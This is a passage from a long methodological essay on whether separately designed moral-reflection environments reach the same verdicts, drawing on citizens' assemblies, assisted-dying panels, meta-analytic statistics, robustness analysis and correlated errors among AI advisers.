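Both projects tested causal hypotheses in short online studies. Landy and colleagues limited their materials to five minutes, and Huber and colleagues limited theirs to 15. Neither project examined the verdicts people reach after long reflection, so the values of τ can't simply be carried over to reflection environments. The spread between those environments could be larger or smaller.

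The spread may be smaller in protected reflection, partly because the coordinators would fix the question and the possible answers. In the two projects, each team also chose what to measure, such as cheating at puzzles or giving to charity, and some of the spread must come from those choices. Participants in a month of reflection would also have time to think of arguments that their designers had left out, which might bring the environments' results closer together.

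On the other hand, designers of a month of reflection make far more decisions than designers of a questionnaire, and those decisions may build on one another. An argument in the first week can affect which books participants borrow in the second and whom they sit with in the third. Landy et al. and Huber et al. both think their own restrictions probably made their designs more alike than usual. Landy et al. also found their teams through their professional networks, which would tend to bring in people who think alike.

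The average also means something different in the two cases. If competition harms moral behaviour in most designs, the average effect is a reasonable estimate of how much harm it usually does. But if reflection environments produce between 40 and 70 per cent yes answers, an average of 55 per cent isn't the conclusion of any group, and it would change if different teams had volunteered. For protected reflection, the spread may therefore matter more than the average.

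Two lessons do carry over. Competent teams can work on the same question in good faith and get opposite results, and expert reviewers may be unable to tell which results to trust. Designers of protected reflection have no obvious reason to think they would do better.

### Three assemblies on electoral reform

Real deliberations last much longer than these experiments. British Columbia in 2004, the Netherlands in 2006 and Ontario in 2006–07 each chose citizens by lot and asked them to recommend an electoral system. All three groups spent many weekends learning about electoral systems, consulting the public and deliberating. *When Citizens Decide* (Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, 2011) compares the three.

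The assemblies reached three different verdicts. In British Columbia, members chose the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives. They preferred it by 123 votes to 31 over a mixed system, in which people vote for a local representative and also for a party, and then recommended it by 146 to 7 (Redekop 2005, *An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*). In Ontario, members chose the mixed system. The single transferable vote was a distant second, according to Ontario's academic director (Rose, *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*). The Dutch members kept their proportional system and recommended letting people vote either for a party or for a person. *Electoral Reform in the Netherlands*, by the American campaign group FairVote, describes the final choice there as one between two reforms.

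The Canadian assemblies chose different systems, each by a large majority. Someone who saw only British Columbia's vote of 146 to 7 might well have thought that almost any group of informed citizens would choose the same system.

Fournier and colleagues say the Canadian verdicts differed because members valued different objectives. British Columbia's members settled on voter choice, local representation and proportionality, according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. Different values may be the whole explanation, since the two provinces had different political histories. In British Columbia, the party with the most votes had lost one recent election, and another had left the opposition with two seats.

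But members' objectives could also have depended on the design. Ontario's members worked from eight principles from a committee of politicians, and later added a ninth. In British Columbia, the first meeting included a lecture called "Our Adversarial Political System", which contrasted systems that produce clear winners and losers with "consensual" ones that represent as many opinions as possible. An observer who then sat in on a discussion group found its members already sympathetic to a less adversarial politics. He later concluded that the staff had influenced the early choice of "core values", which may have kept members from assessing the options entirely for themselves.

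These details come from *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, a review by the policy scholar Richard French (2012) of the book by Fournier and colleagues and an earlier book. French thinks it likely that the staff unintentionally brought their own intellectual commitments and values to the work, and that these influenced the members.

#### Whether the staff steered the members

Fournier and colleagues found no sign that the staff had been biased in presenting the options. Surveys suggested that members didn't feel led in any direction. Rose reports that 93 per cent of members in Ontario called the staff's presentation of the options very or somewhat unbiased. But Fournier and colleagues concede that the members knew almost nothing about electoral systems at the start and had to learn quickly. French quotes them as saying, "It is hard to believe that the experts had no influence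 at all".

The surveys have the usual weakness of an endorsement test, and people who know nothing about a subject are especially badly placed to judge whether an introduction to it is balanced. Three of the book's five authors had also taught the assemblies they were assessing. Kenneth Carty designed and delivered the sessions in British Columbia with a colleague, Jonathan Rose was the academic director in Ontario, and Henk van der Kolk was one of the two teachers in the Netherlands. They knew things about the events that outsiders didn't, and it was against their own interest to admit that experts probably had some influence. Still, people who taught an assembly are not ideal judges of whether its teachers steered it. French regrets that they didn't study the academic director.

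#### What the comparison can't separate

The three assemblies differed in population, political history, teachers, timetable and starting point. The Dutch, for example, already had a proportional system and were choosing what to change about it, while the Canadians were deciding whether to have one at all. Citizens were not randomly assigned to the assemblies, so we can't tell how much of the difference in verdicts came from the designs.

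The designs weren't independent either. Rose says that British Columbia's assembly provided the rough template for Ontario's, and that Ontario's organisers spoke to British Columbia's staff and members before they began. They made two deliberate changes: a panel of former politicians talked about their work, and members held mock elections under different systems to choose their snacks. Dutch officials visited both provinces. The process report of the Dutch assembly, the Burgerforum Kiesstelsel (2006), says the Dutch officials copied British Columbia's division into learning, consultation and decision, and used its teaching programme as an example for their own. Learning from an earlier success is a sensible way to run a good assembly, but it makes the three assemblies a poor test of what happens when teams work separately.

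The Canadian assemblies did agree on replacing the existing system. Only 11 members voted to keep it in British Columbia and 16 in Ontario. But the two assemblies also recruited in similar ways. About 6 per cent of people invited responded, and Rose thinks an invitation to examine electoral reform may have appealed most to people who already wanted it. Agreement like this may come from a cause the environments share, and comparing them can't reveal that cause.

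The idea behind mini-publics implies that any other representative assembly in British Columbia, with the same resources, would also have chosen the single transferable vote, but French doubts it. Because the province had already recruited the assembly's members, it could have tested this for a fraction of the cost of a new project by dividing them at random between two assemblies with different teachers.

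### Panels on assisted dying

Assisted dying is a more clearly moral question than the choice of an electoral system, and panels in France, Jersey and England gave similar answers to it. In Jersey's citizens' jury of 2021, 78 per cent of the 23 members thought the island should permit assisted dying. About 76 per cent of the members who voted in France's citizens' convention of 2022 and 2023 favoured some form of it. In 2024, 20 of 28 members (71 per cent) of a jury for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics supported changing the law in England.

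The French convention had 184 members and met in Paris over nine weekends, while Jersey's much smaller jury met online. If their results come within a few points of each other despite these differences, the format may not matter very much.

However, the agreement is only limited evidence that the design had little influence. The panels in Jersey and England had so few members that each result could easily be 15 points too high or too low by chance, which could hide a fairly large effect of the design. Polls had also found majorities in favour of assisted dying in France and England before the panels met, so members may have kept the views they arrived with. In that case, the panels show that none of the designs overturned a popular opinion, but not how the designs would affect a question on which people are undecided. The three percentages also can't settle an opponent's suspicion that the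 organisers were biased, since all three panels could have left out the same argument.

A robustness test would improve on this comparison by asking all participants for a verdict before they start and assigning them to panels at random. A rise in support from 60 to 75 per cent in every environment would be far more informative than three panels that ended near 75 per cent from unknown starting points.

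### What it would cost

The Dutch assembly's budget gives some idea of the expense. It was €5.1 million, not counting staff. More than half went on communication, which several environments could share. The ten weekend meetings, each lasting from Friday afternoon to Saturday afternoon, cost €1.21 million, or about €860 per member per meeting. Teaching and training cost another €490,000.

If a day of protected reflection cost as much as one of those meetings, a month for 100 people would cost about €2.6 million in 2006 prices. Ten environments would cost €26 million, plus perhaps €5 million for ten separate teaching programmes. A government could afford that for a question of lasting importance. Using 45 environments, as Huber and colleagues did, would cost about €116 million for a month and €1.4 billion for a year, excluding teaching. These figures are rough. A long stay should cost less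 per day than a conference, but participants would also need to be paid for the work they missed.

Independence, recruitment or dropout may be a harder problem than money. Environments that run for years would have to stay independent throughout, while staff change jobs, participants write home and journalists report on early results. A team may start to worry about its own environment if it hears that participants in every other one are leaning towards yes. Few people would let a lottery decide where they live for several years, and those who would are probably unusual. More participants would also leave than in a shorter study. Of the 143 people who started in the Dutch assembly, six dropped out over eight months, two of them because they disagreed with how the process was going. A similar dropout rate would matter little over a month but could add up over a decade, particularly if it differed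 between environments.

A practical compromise is to run many short environments and a few long ones. We could use the short ones to estimate how much results depend on the design, and to find environments whose results are unusual enough to inspect before building a longer version. However, the design's influence might grow or fade with time. For example, participants might absorb a framing within a month but need longer to see past it.

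The long environments can help answer that question while they are still running, if the coordinators collect private verdicts at regular intervals. If τ falls from 12 points after a month to 8 after six months and 4 after two years, the environments are converging, and the early differences probably reflected the order in which participants met the arguments. If τ instead grows from 12 points to 20, the designers' choices are having more influence over time, and extending the stay would make the problem worse. Participants shouldn't see these interim results, because a group that learns it is in the minority may change its answer for that reason alone.

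Pairs of teams could also exchange materials partway through. After a year, each environment would receive the other's readings and advisers, and the coordinators would check whether its participants moved towards the other group's verdict. If they did, they might have been missing something, or the new material might have steered them as the old material had. Comparing the two groups would help tell these apart. If both end up near the same answer after seeing everything, the original gap probably came from what each team had left out. If they swap answers, whoever supplied the latest material is deciding the result.

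## How much agreement counts as convergence?

The results from different environments will never be identical, so the coordinators' published plan has to state what should agree, and how closely, for the results to count as convergence.

### What could agree

Verdicts are the simplest thing to compare, for example through the share of participants who say that people living a thousand years from now count equally.

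If participants can choose between several answers, the coordinators could instead compare how the answers rank by popularity. Suppose the choices are that future people count equally, count for less or don't count at all. In one environment 45, 35 and 20 per cent choose these answers, and in another 60, 25 and 15 per cent do. Support for "equally" differs by 15 points, but the ranking is the same in both environments. That is enough agreement for someone who only needs to know which answer is most popular.

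Groups can also agree on a verdict but not on the reasons. In one environment, most people who say yes may think that a date of birth can't affect what a person is owed. In another, they may think that each generation owes its successors what it received from its ancestors. The two groups agree about people in the year 3000, but they could easily disagree about strangers in distant countries, because the argument about ancestors gives no reason to help them. Agreement on reasons is a better guide to what participants would say about a new question.

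Finally, people who start from different views may move towards the same one. Suppose participants rate how much a future person's interests count, from 0 to 100, and those who started near 20 and those who started near 90 all end near 60. This wouldn't happen if people had simply kept their opinions. Chance could produce a weaker version of the pattern, though, because someone who gives an unusually high answer on a whim will probably give a more ordinary one next time. The coordinators can largely avoid this problem by asking everyone twice before the month begins, then using the first answer to sort people into groups and measuring change from the second.

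### Why agreement on a vague verdict is cheap

Nearly everyone would agree that future people matter, so if groups in five environments all reached this conclusion, their agreement would show very little. They might still disagree completely about what present people should give up.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, asked people eligible for jury service about personal injury cases. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but the amounts of money they awarded varied much more.

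Discussion doesn't necessarily make different groups' conclusions converge. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman's *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. Juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had wanted beforehand. Although they tended to move in the same direction, the study found that deliberation made awards even less predictable.

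Precise questions can also exaggerate disagreement. Two people who want equally severe punishment may name different dollar awards, because the scale has no upper limit and they may have different ideas of what a severe sum is. A good question for protected reflection would be concrete but limit the range of answers. For example, participants could say what share of a fixed budget they would spend on preventing harm in the distant future.

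### Separating design from chance

Suppose five teams build environments for the yes-or-no question about future people, and a lottery assigns 200 participants to each. The shares who answer yes are 62, 66, 58, 71 and 63 per cent. A simple model divides each result into three parts:

result in environment *j* = common verdict + design influence in environment *j* + chance

The common verdict is the average result that environments of this kind would produce given unlimited environments and participants. It needn't be the correct moral answer. Medical researchers use the same model to combine trials of a treatment. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns that the average is accurate only if the studies' biases are symmetrical, which it considers unlikely. A bias shared by all five environments would therefore shift the common verdict.

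The five results have a mean of 64 per cent and differ from it by −2, 2, −6, 7 and −1 points. The squares of these differences add up to 94. Dividing by four, which is one less than the number of environments, gives an observed variance of 23.5.

If participants answer independently, the variance expected from chance is 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 200, which is about 11.5 in squared percentage points. Subtracting this from 23.5 leaves 12, so the between-design spread τ is √12, or about 3.5 points, about equal to the typical chance error in one environment. In the competition experiments, Huber and colleagues found a spread about 1.6 times the average chance error.

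### Predicting a sixth environment

A value of τ is hard to interpret by itself. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed turning it into a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true result of a new study similar to the existing ones. The formula is:

mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, √(23.5 ÷ 5), or about 2.2 points, so the square root in the formula is about 4.1. The multiplier *t* adjusts for the small amount of data. With five environments, the original method uses a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives 3.18. The interval is therefore 64 ± 13, or about 51 to 77 per cent.

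If a sixth team built a similar environment, its true result would probably be in this range, which runs from a bare majority saying yes to more than three quarters. The percentage the team observed with 200 participants would also vary by chance, which widens the range to about 47 to 81 per cent. Someone who treated the five environments as one survey of 1,000 people would instead report 64 per cent with a margin of error of 3 points, but that margin leaves out τ.

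Statisticians disagree about which *t* distribution to use. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* notes that the original choice has no convincing theoretical basis. Cochrane's current formula uses one more degree of freedom, which narrows the interval to about 53 to 75. Both versions assume that the true results follow a bell curve, which five environments are too few to check. Cochrane encourages prediction intervals when there are about five studies or more, but warns that with few studies they can be "spuriously wide or spuriously narrow".

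The estimate of τ is itself very uncertain, which the prediction interval doesn't fully convey. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* therefore recommends also reporting a confidence interval for τ. One standard method, Q-profile, includes every value of τ under which the observed variation would not be surprising. For the five environments, the interval runs from 0 to about 13.5 points. Five environments are too few to show whether the designs had no influence or so much that about a third of similar environments would have true results more than 13 points from the average.

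More environments would narrow the interval. With the same observed variance, ten environments of 200 people would give an interval from 0 to about 8 points, and twenty would give one from about 1.4 to 6.2 points.

### When participants talk to each other

Participants who spend a month together won't answer independently. Suppose they discuss the question in groups of ten, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1. One persuasive member might cause a correlation this weak, yet it multiplies the chance variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. Two hundred participants then provide only as much information as about 105 people who never met.

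| | Independent answers | Discussion in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Observed variance | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Variance expected from chance | 11.5 | 21.9 |
| Best estimate of τ | 3.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval for τ | 0 to 13.5 points | 0 to 13.1 points |
| Prediction interval | 51 to 77% | 56 to 72% |

The designs now seem to matter much less, although the results are the same. Chance explains most of the variation, and if the correlation were 0.12, the best estimate of τ would be zero. But the upper end of the confidence interval for τ has hardly moved. The prediction interval is narrower even though the data contain less information, so anyone who saw only that interval would be too confident. It narrowed because its formula uses the best estimate of τ.

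The coordinators can estimate the correlation by comparing the 20 groups within each environment, provided the groups don't mix. If all 200 participants in an environment talk to each other, they form one group, and the coordinators can't tell whether an unusual result came from the design or from how the discussions happened to go.

Chance can have a large effect when people see what others think. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that placed Americans in separate "worlds" with identical designs. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from these experiments, in which participants said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. In eight of the worlds, participants first learned which party's supporters had agreed more so far. For 19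 of the 20 statements, supporters of the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up agreeing more than the other party's supporters in at least one world.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues attribute such reversals to people's tendency to favour whichever option is ahead, even narrowly. Suppose people would choose "yes" over "no" by 55 to 45 if the two were tied, and an option becomes 20 points more likely to be chosen when it moves from just behind to just ahead. In a long sequence of choices, "no" would then gain a lasting majority at least 13 per cent of the time. Reversals are rare when people clearly prefer one option. In another experiment, mostly about matters of taste, the less popular option never kept its lead, even after the researchers gave it a false head start of about 110 votes to 10.

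These participants answered in sequence and didn't discuss the statements. Still, the coordinators should worry most about luck when participants are evenly divided on a question, and that is also when it matters most to keep interim results from the participants.

### Failing to find a difference

A standard significance test on the five results gives a p-value of about 0.09 if participants answered independently, and about 0.37 if they talked in groups of ten. Neither is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the same data are compatible with a τ of 13 points. Cochrane points out in its advice on comparing groups of studies that a non-significant result may simply reflect a lack of information. The organisers could truthfully announce that they had found no significant difference between the environments, but many readers would take this to mean that the design didn't matter, which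 the test doesn't show.

Studies of deliberation often have few groups, even when they have many participants. ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom* reports nearly identical results on most measures for 24 mock juries that met in person and 30 that met online. That is encouraging for measures such as how attentive individual jurors were. But if half of the juries in each format had found for the plaintiff, the margin of error for the difference between formats would be about 27 percentage points, so online meetings could change many verdicts without the study detecting it.

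#### Setting a margin in advance

To show that environments agree, the coordinators need to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out any larger difference. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of agreement, so a small or noisy study will fail the test instead of passing by default.

Two of the five environments had results of 62 and 63 per cent. If participants answered independently, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference, which is the usual one for this test, runs from about −7 to 9 points, so the pair would meet a margin of 10 points but not one of 5. If participants talked in groups of ten, the interval runs from about −10 to 12, and the pair would fail even the 10-point margin.

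With several environments, it makes more sense to set one margin for τ than one for every pair. Suppose the coordinators require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for τ to be below 5 points. A τ of 5 would put about 95 per cent of environments within 10 points of the common verdict. The five environments fail because their interval reaches 13.5. Even if the designs had no influence, five environments of this size would pass less than one time in five. Twenty would pass about nine times in ten if participants answered independently, but only about half the time if they talked in groups of ten.

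The right margin depends on what people will do with the verdict. If a simple majority decides, the five environments give the same result, because all of them are above 50 per cent. If a change to the constitution requires two thirds, only the environment with 71 per cent reaches the threshold, and a difference of a few points can change the result. People who disagree about the moral question should set the margin together before the month begins. Otherwise, designers who want to report convergence would be tempted to choose a wide margin, and their critics a narrow one.

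Adding simulated environments, in which AI systems play the participants, could make the environments appear to agree more than they do. Organisers may want to add them because twenty environments would be expensive, but *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives a reason not to.

The paper also describes a measurement problem that could affect human environments. Its records of human discussions kept each person's last known answer, even if that person had stopped taking part, while every language model had to give a final answer. If teams running different environments collect verdicts in such different ways, the levels of agreement they measure aren't comparable.

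### Groups that agree with themselves

A group's verdict may also look reliable because the group would give it again. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by reconvening the same online juries on similar cases. Jurors would normally remember what they had decided together, so the researchers changed the pseudonyms that jurors saw to hide that the group had met before.

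Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, although they had expected early remarks to send the same jury in different directions on different occasions. The legal publisher JD Supra reports that in 259 online trials with 1,403 participants, groups' decisions were consistent with their earlier ones about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent when the researchers combined the votes of people who hadn't deliberated.

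However, Hu and colleagues found that this consistency arose partly because discussion strengthened the majority opinion a jury started with. A jury that leans towards yes may become firmly in favour each time it meets, while another that leans towards no becomes firmly opposed. Each jury would be consistent, but the two would disagree more than they did before deliberating. If the same people reach the same verdict twice, that is therefore weak evidence that other people would reach it.

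Hardening also makes each environment's results noisier. If every group of ten ended up unanimous, 200 participants would provide only as much information as 20 independent people. With an average of 64 per cent saying yes, the environments' results would then have a standard deviation of almost 11 percentage points from chance alone. The coordinators could check for hardening by asking participants for a private verdict before their first discussion. If the groups' final verdicts mostly exaggerate their initial majorities, the discussions may have made participants more confident without giving them many new reasons.

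### Whether reflection brings views together

People who reflect well may reach different conclusions, even without group pressure or a biased adviser. Freivogel (2023) studied this in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, using computer simulations of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgments and principles until they fit together.

Each simulated person begins with commitments and looks for a theory that accounts for them. The program then adjusts the theory and the commitments in turn. It scores each combination on how well the theory accounts for the commitments (with a weight of 0.55), how simple and wide-ranging the theory is (0.35), and how close the commitments are to the original ones (0.10). In one example, a person believes that a bystander may divert a trolley to save five people, but that nobody may push a man in front of it or frame an innocent person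 to save hostages. The program arrives at the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, so the person gives up the belief that diverting the trolley is permissible.

For the main simulations, Freivogel generated 13,000 networks of arguments, each about seven abstract sentences, and ran the process from two random starting points in each. About half of the 26,000 runs (13,621) reached a full equilibrium. Of the starting points for these runs, 77 per cent led to a single equilibrium. The other 23 per cent led to more than one, because the program sometimes found two adjustments equally good and chose between them at random. In these cases, the same person with the same initial beliefs and arguments could reach different conclusions.

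People with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to a single equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 27 per cent of these pairs. Reflection did raise the share of compatible pairs, meaning those in which two people could combine their commitments without contradiction, from 7 per cent to 31 per cent. But 17 per cent of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

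Freivogel also tested the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. In 30 further networks, the program tried every possible set of starting commitments. In a typical network, about 870 starting points reached equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different final positions, so reflection ruled out most combinations of views. But it didn't rule out any individual claim, because in every network each sentence was part of some final position, and so was its negation.

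On this model, disagreement between participants would not be a sign that an environment had failed. Baumgaertner and Lassiter reached a similar conclusion with another model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). Every member of a simulated community was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria.

The amount of agreement also depended on how the simulated people reasoned. When Freivogel gave more weight to simple, wide-ranging theories, more of the final positions were compatible. An adviser who favours simple principles might therefore make participants agree more, and designers who want to report convergence would have a reason to choose such an adviser.

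The simulations are limited because their sentences had no moral content, their starting points were random, and the simulated people never met. Freivogel thinks that real people who reach very different conclusions should doubt whether they have all reached equilibrium, and should keep reflecting in light of the disagreement. Nobody knows whether this would bring them closer together.

### How to read divergence

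If results differ by more than chance would explain, the designs influenced them. But a large τ has at least three possible explanations, which call for different responses. Some environments may have steered participants in ways they would reject, for example by leaving out an important argument. The participants' values may be under-defined, so that reasonable designs lead to different answers. Or the participants may not have had enough time to finish thinking.

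In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor notes that different outcomes from repeated reflection may also mean that the method is unreliable. The coordinators can't tell which explanation is right from how much the outcomes differ, so they need other evidence.

Too little time is the easiest explanation to test. If participants need longer, τ should fall over a longer stay, and participants should still be changing their minds when the month ends. Gelastopoulos and colleagues suspect that in some of the worlds where the less appealing option was ahead, a more appealing one would have taken the lead in a longer trial, especially where the worlds' results were still widely scattered. But if participants have stopped changing their minds and the gap remains, more time will probably not help.

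The coordinators can check for steering by fixing suspected faults and seeing whether the result changes. Suppose four environments end near 60 per cent and a fifth at 85, and critics find that the fifth environment's readings omit the case for special obligations to family. The coordinators could add the missing chapters and run that environment again with new participants. If the result falls to about 60, the omission was probably responsible, but if it stays at 85, something else is. The readings in the other four environments deserve the same inspection, because those environments could agree and still be wrong.

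If a gap between verdicts remains after more time, repairs and an exchange of materials, the most plausible explanation is that the participants' values are under-defined. The coordinators could then ask participants whether they might reasonably have reached the other verdict. If some say that they might, and that nothing they believed on arrival settles the matter, that would support this explanation, though people can be wrong about what they would have concluded.

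Asking about several moral questions in every environment would also help. If the environments disagree even about whether slavery is wrong, at least one of them probably has a serious fault. If they agree on most questions but not on how to weigh future people against living ones, participants' values may not settle that question. But a biased adviser could also produce this pattern, because it would have the most influence where participants' views are least settled. Both explanations can be true at once, since an adviser's bias may turn a question that participants' values leave open into a confident majority for yes.

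## When does agreement between environments mislead?

Suppose four teams build environments for the question about people living a thousand years from now, and a clear majority answers yes in each. The results meet the standard for convergence that the coordinators set in advance. The participants' values may explain this agreement, but so may anything else the environments have in common, such as an adviser or an assumption that every team took for granted. A shared bias moves all the results together, so it doesn't show up in the between-design spread.

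### Independent lies

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since 1966, when the population biologist Richard Levins defended a method called robustness analysis. Biologists' models leave out most of the detail of real animals, so no single model deserves much trust. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways and looking for results they all produce. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) quotes his summary: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Levins thought the shared results were unlikely to depend on any one simplification.

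In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to robustness analysis, calling it a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only under unusual circumstances (Weisberg 2006, *Robustness Analysis*). It works, for example, when biologists already know that at least one of the models is true, because anything that all the models imply must then be true. But if every model is false, they may agree because they share a falsehood, and comparing them involves no new observation of animals.

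The complaint that agreement between models isn't based on observation mostly doesn't apply to protected reflection, because each environment collects verdicts from new people, while a model only works out the consequences of its assumptions. But four environments can share a fault just as four models can, so the complaint that models may agree because they share a false assumption applies in full.

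Environments would be statistically independent if learning that one had misled its participants made it no more likely that the next had too. Critics of robustness analysis object that models rarely meet this kind of condition. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) defend the method against this objection in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*. Harris sides with the critics in *The epistemic value of independent lies*. She argues that the independence Kuorikoski and colleagues relied on is unfeasible, and that even a more plausible version of their argument fails in most cases, if not all.

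Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* proposes a different account of what makes tests diverse. On this account, a new test adds support if it could rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests had not ruled out. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was that they were alive. Looking at fresh pollen from a hundred more plants could not have ruled this out. Brown ruled it out by finding that powdered glass and stone moved in the same way.

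*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) argues that this account has limits when scientists apply it to models. It seems better suited to environments, because designers can remove a suspected influence and see what real participants then conclude. If nine environments with the same AI adviser agreed, agreement from a tenth with that adviser would rule out little except chance, while agreement from a tenth without it could rule out the adviser as the explanation.

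### What a shared bias does to the odds

Agreement between environments can be much weaker evidence when they share a bias. Suppose an environment's majority says yes with probability 0.9 if yes is the participants' own view, and 0.3 if it isn't. One yes is then three times as likely in the first case as in the second. If the environments err independently, four yes verdicts give a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. Someone who began with even odds should then be almost 99 per cent confident that yes is the participants' own view.

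Now add a 0.2 chance of a shared bias that makes every environment say yes, whatever the participants' own view is. The likelihood ratio becomes:

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁴) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴) = 0.725 ÷ 0.206 ≈ 3.5

The same person should now be only 78 per cent confident. Adding more environments can't solve the problem. The ratio's numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and its denominator can't fall below 0.2, because the bias alone produces unanimous agreement that often. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

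| Environments, all saying yes | No shared bias | 5% chance of shared bias | 20% chance of shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 81 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.3 | 1.5 |

If the environments may be biased, the ratio eventually falls as more of them agree. Even when yes is the participants' own view, each environment has a one in ten chance of producing a no, so about two in twenty should produce one. Twenty yes verdicts in a row are therefore suspicious, and bias becomes the most likely explanation.

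For the same reason, a dissenting result can strengthen the case. If nine environments produce a yes and one produces a no, a bias that always produces a yes can't be at work, and the ratio is about 2,800. But this figure depends heavily on the assumption that the bias never fails. If the bias produces a yes in each environment with probability 0.95, the same results give a ratio of only about 6.

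Nobody knows the real chance of a shared bias, and 20 per cent is only an illustration. But the calculation shows that reducing this chance can strengthen the evidence more than adding environments. Four unanimous environments with a 5 per cent chance of shared bias provide stronger evidence than any number with a 20 per cent chance.

### The same menu

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tried to find out by experiment what people consider a fair distribution of income. They put real people in a version of Rawls's original position. Groups of five students studied four principles and then tried to agree on one before they knew which income each of them would get. The four principles were:

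- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is Rawls's principle
- make the average income as high as possible, which the economist John Harsanyi defended
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

The group's choice affected how much real money each student took home. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 chose the guaranteed minimum, ten chose the highest average, and only one chose Rawls's principle. The guaranteed minimum was the most popular choice at all four universities, in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. At the time, Manitoba had a socialist government, Poland was communist, and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take this as evidence that the principle's appeal doesn't depend on culture.

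The groups agreed less about how high the minimum should be. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year in North America, depending on the university, and $19,700 in Poland. The procedure also differed by accident. Polish groups had to vote after five minutes, while North American groups decided when to stop talking. All seven groups that failed to reach a required unanimous decision were Polish.

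Students in Warsaw and Winnipeg had different governments and backgrounds, but the researchers gave them the same list of four principles, all about the pattern of incomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that justice depends instead on how people came by what they have. At least one student thought along similar lines, saying that people who study and contribute more should earn more, and that "Welfare is not justice". No principle on the list expressed this view well. The guaranteed minimum also looks like a sensible compromise between Rawls and Harsanyi, and people may like a compromise whenever a list offers one. Repeating the experiment at a fifth university with the same list would not have tested either possibility.

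The transcripts suggest that the menu does not fully explain the students' answer. Students said that nobody should starve and that people need a reason to work, and they would probably have said this whatever was on the menu. The menu may have mattered more for the exact form of their answer.

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents also favoured the guaranteed minimum, and did so more uniformly than people had, although the language model and the language of the agents' descriptions affected the results. This agreement only weakly supports the original finding, because the agents considered the same principles as the people had, and the models had probably learned from texts about Rawls and perhaps from accounts of the experiment itself.

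Teams building environments for the question about future people could easily present the same set of views without communicating. Philosophers usually frame the question as a conflict between impartiality and special ties to family and neighbours. If all four teams do the same, no participant will read the case for caring about the survival of a language, a religion or a landscape rather than future individuals. The four groups may then all answer yes because nobody offered them a different way to care about the year 3000.

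### The same AI

Teams may choose the same AI adviser, and even different advisers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

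Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If four teams each look for the best adviser available, their advisers will tend to make the same errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with a trusted answer. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Correlated errors reduce the information that judges provide, just as discussion does for participants in the same group, so these three provide only as much as about 1.4 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information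 than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. On the main set of questions, the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Human annotators weren't independent either, but their comparable figure was higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 depending on the questions.

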